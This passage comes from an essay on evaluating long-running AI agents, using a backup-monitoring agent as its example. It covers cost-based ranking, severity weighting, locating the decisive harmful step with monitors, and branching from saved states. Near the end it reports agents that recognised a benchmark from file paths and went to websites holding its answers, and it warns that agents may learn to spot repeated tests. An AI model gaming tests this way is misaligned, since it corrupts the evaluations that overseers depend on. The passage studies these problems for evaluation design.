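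This is $200,000 + $50,000 = $250,000 for A and $100,000 + $500,000 = $600,000 for B. B would score higher on a test that contained only corrupted backups, because it catches 90 per cent of them and A catches 80 per cent, but choosing B over A would cost the company $350,000 more on average.

The ranking depends on the base rate. The table also includes an agent that never raises an alarm.

| Corrupted backups per 10,000 hours | Agent A | Agent B | Never raises an alarm |
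|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $52,000 | $501,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | $70,000 | $510,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $250,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 4.5 | $950,000 | $950,000 | $4,500,000 |
| 10 | $2,050,000 | $1,500,000 | $10,000,000 |

A and B have the same expected loss at 4.5 events per 10,000 hours. Above that rate, B's extra hits outweigh its extra false alarms. Below about one event per 160,000 hours, even A's false alarms outweigh the disasters it prevents.

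Choosing between the agents may take a smaller test than measuring their miss rates precisely. Suppose each agent faces 30 independent corrupted backups, and A misses six while B misses three. The 95 per cent intervals for their miss rates are wide, at 8 to 39 per cent for A and 2 to 27 per cent for B. But if the false-alarm rates are right, A's expected cost is between about $127,000 and $436,000 and B's is between $521,000 and $765,000, so the company can choose A without knowing for certain that B catches more. Showing that B's miss rate is lower, with the usual 80 per cent chance of success, would take roughly 200 independent events per agent.

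### Reporting severe failures separately

An expected cost is an average of outcomes that can differ widely. If exactly one backup is corrupted, agent A's expected cost of $250,000 comes from an 80 per cent chance of paying $50,000 and a 20 per cent chance of paying $1.05 million. A company that couldn't survive losing its database might reasonably pay more for agent B.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, so better results elsewhere can't make up for any decline in safety. A company could do the same by rejecting every agent whose miss rate might exceed 25 per cent and then choosing the cheapest of the rest.

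Severity weights solve the problem only if they reflect the real range of harm. Rabanser and colleagues give violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst kind counts four times as much as the mildest. A lost database costs 2,000 times as much as a needless call. Another tester might add up such weights over 10,000 hours, which Rabanser and colleagues don't do. With a weight of 0.25 for each false alarm and 1 for each miss, A would have 25.2 points of harm and B 250.1. The agent that never raises an alarm would have only 1 point and look by far the safest, although it has the highest expected cost.

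Results should report severe failures separately, along with the number of opportunities the agent had to commit them. On Princeton's reliability tracker, the newest models break far fewer rules overall than older ones, but severe violations still occur.

### Finding the decisive step

When the agent deletes the database, its log contains hundreds of hours of work, and the final deletion may be the least informative part. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap* and observed that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers increasingly assess individual steps instead.

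Models aren't yet good at finding the harmful step. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 records of agents' work, averaging 24 steps. Nobody attacks the agent in these records, but it may make a dangerous mistake. *HINTBench* asks models whether each run was unsafe and which steps made it so. The table shows their scores out of 100 on the 536 synthetic records.

| | Is the run unsafe? | Which steps? | Which steps, and which of five kinds of error? |
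|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 59 | 46 |
| Trained people | 91 | 90 | 82 |

An answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the right one. That margin covers seven steps, or 29 per cent of an average record, so a lucky guess is quite likely. The same seven steps would cover less than 2 per cent of a 480-hour log. When the record stopped straight after the first risky action, models did worse, and the best score for recognising danger was 64. A monitor that has to intervene in time may therefore do much worse than its score on finished runs suggests.

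The visible mistake often follows from an earlier one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to the failure. The median position of that error was 18 per cent of the way through the run. For 88 of the runs, people had already marked the decisive step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The first error came before that step in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and after it in 11. Typically, a plan or list of facts already contained a false assumption, and the agent acted on it at the decisive step.

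In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. Tests should therefore record separately whether the agent saw the evidence, mentioned it and acted on it. They should also check the harness, because in 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attribute the failure to some other agent in 21 of them.

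These findings have serious limits. A language model did the tracing, and no human checked its work. The runs were mostly short question-answering and programming tasks, and none affected outside systems the way deleting a backup would.

Saved states offer a more direct method, though it has only been proposed for tests of this kind. The tester returns to several points in the failed run, stages the same corrupted backup from each and counts the misses. Suppose there is one miss in 20 branches from hour 100, one in 20 from hour 200 and twelve in 20 from hour 300. Something between hours 200 and 300 made the agent much worse. The tester can narrow this down with more branches and might find that a summary written in hour 240 left out the instruction to call an engineer. Restoring that instruction and running another 20 branches would test the explanation. One routine is enough here because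 the tester is trying to explain only this run.

If the miss rate is high from every saved point, including the first, the fault probably lies in the original instructions, the model or the basic plan. Such faults may be common, since in 56 of the 95 runs the model that did the tracing judged that going back to an earlier state would have repeated the failure, because the error was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule.

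### Published parts and proposals

| Part of the design | Closest published example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults and a run without an agent | Tian and colleagues | Quiet periods of realistic length |
| No-event episodes | Maldaner and colleagues | Runs longer than about 40 minutes |
| Harmless look-alikes | *SREGym* | Problems with no real fault |
| Branches from saved states | Nakash and colleagues | Weeks of routine before the branch |
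| Clustered error bars | Miller | Application to branched runs of agents |
| Locating harmful steps | Wang and colleagues, in HINTBench | Records of hundreds of hours |
| Separate control of length, monotony and event rate | Proposal | |
| Scoring the return to normal work | Proposal | |
| Ranking agents by cost at the real base rate | Proposal | |

### Objections

The company may not know the base rate, but it often needs to know only whether the rate is above or below the break-even point. If its logs cover 10,000 hours without a corrupted backup, and would have shown one, the rule of three puts the rate below 3 per 10,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence. That is below the break-even point of 4.5, so A is the better choice. If a lost database cost $5 million, the break-even point would fall to 0.9, and the same logs wouldn't be enough to tell whether the rate is above or below it. The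 results should then show the ranking for rates above and below that point.

A harder problem is that testers can't script an event that nobody has thought of. Tian and colleagues draw on a catalogue of 700 faults, but it includes only faults that someone knew how to cause and could confirm had visible effects. A tester can get some idea of how an agent handles surprises by staging kinds of fault that its instructions don't mention alongside kinds that they do. If the agent catches 90 per cent of the faults of the kinds mentioned and 40 per cent of the rest, its high score depends on being told what to look for. A second team could also write faults that the agent's developers never see, though these measures only reduce the problem.

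Long runs are expensive even with branches. The 40 routines in the full design would take 19,200 hours of agent time before the first staged event. It makes sense to start with ten monotonous routines without real faults and compare the miss rates at hour 48 and hour 480. If the rates are close and the error bars are narrow, the company can rely on shorter tests for that agent and harness, but it should repeat the comparison when either changes. If the harness starts each hour with an empty context and no notes, the money is better spent on testing the trigger.

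Finally, agents may learn to recognise a repeated test. Restoring a saved state partly solves this problem, because the restored agent has no record of earlier branches, whereas an airport screener remembers that an earlier threat was artificial. A tester can therefore stage hundreds of emergencies without teaching the restored agent to expect them.

This doesn't help if the surroundings give the test away. Princeton's researchers found that file paths in their setup contained the name of a well-known benchmark, and that agents often went straight to websites that held its answers. They removed the name and blocked the sites. For the backup agent, the tester should also generate new server names, routines and faults for each round and keep some of them private. Agents can also become too familiar with the scoring rules. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that if developers train agents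 with the same kind of step-by-step scores that testers use, training and testing may rely on the same mistaken idea of progress.
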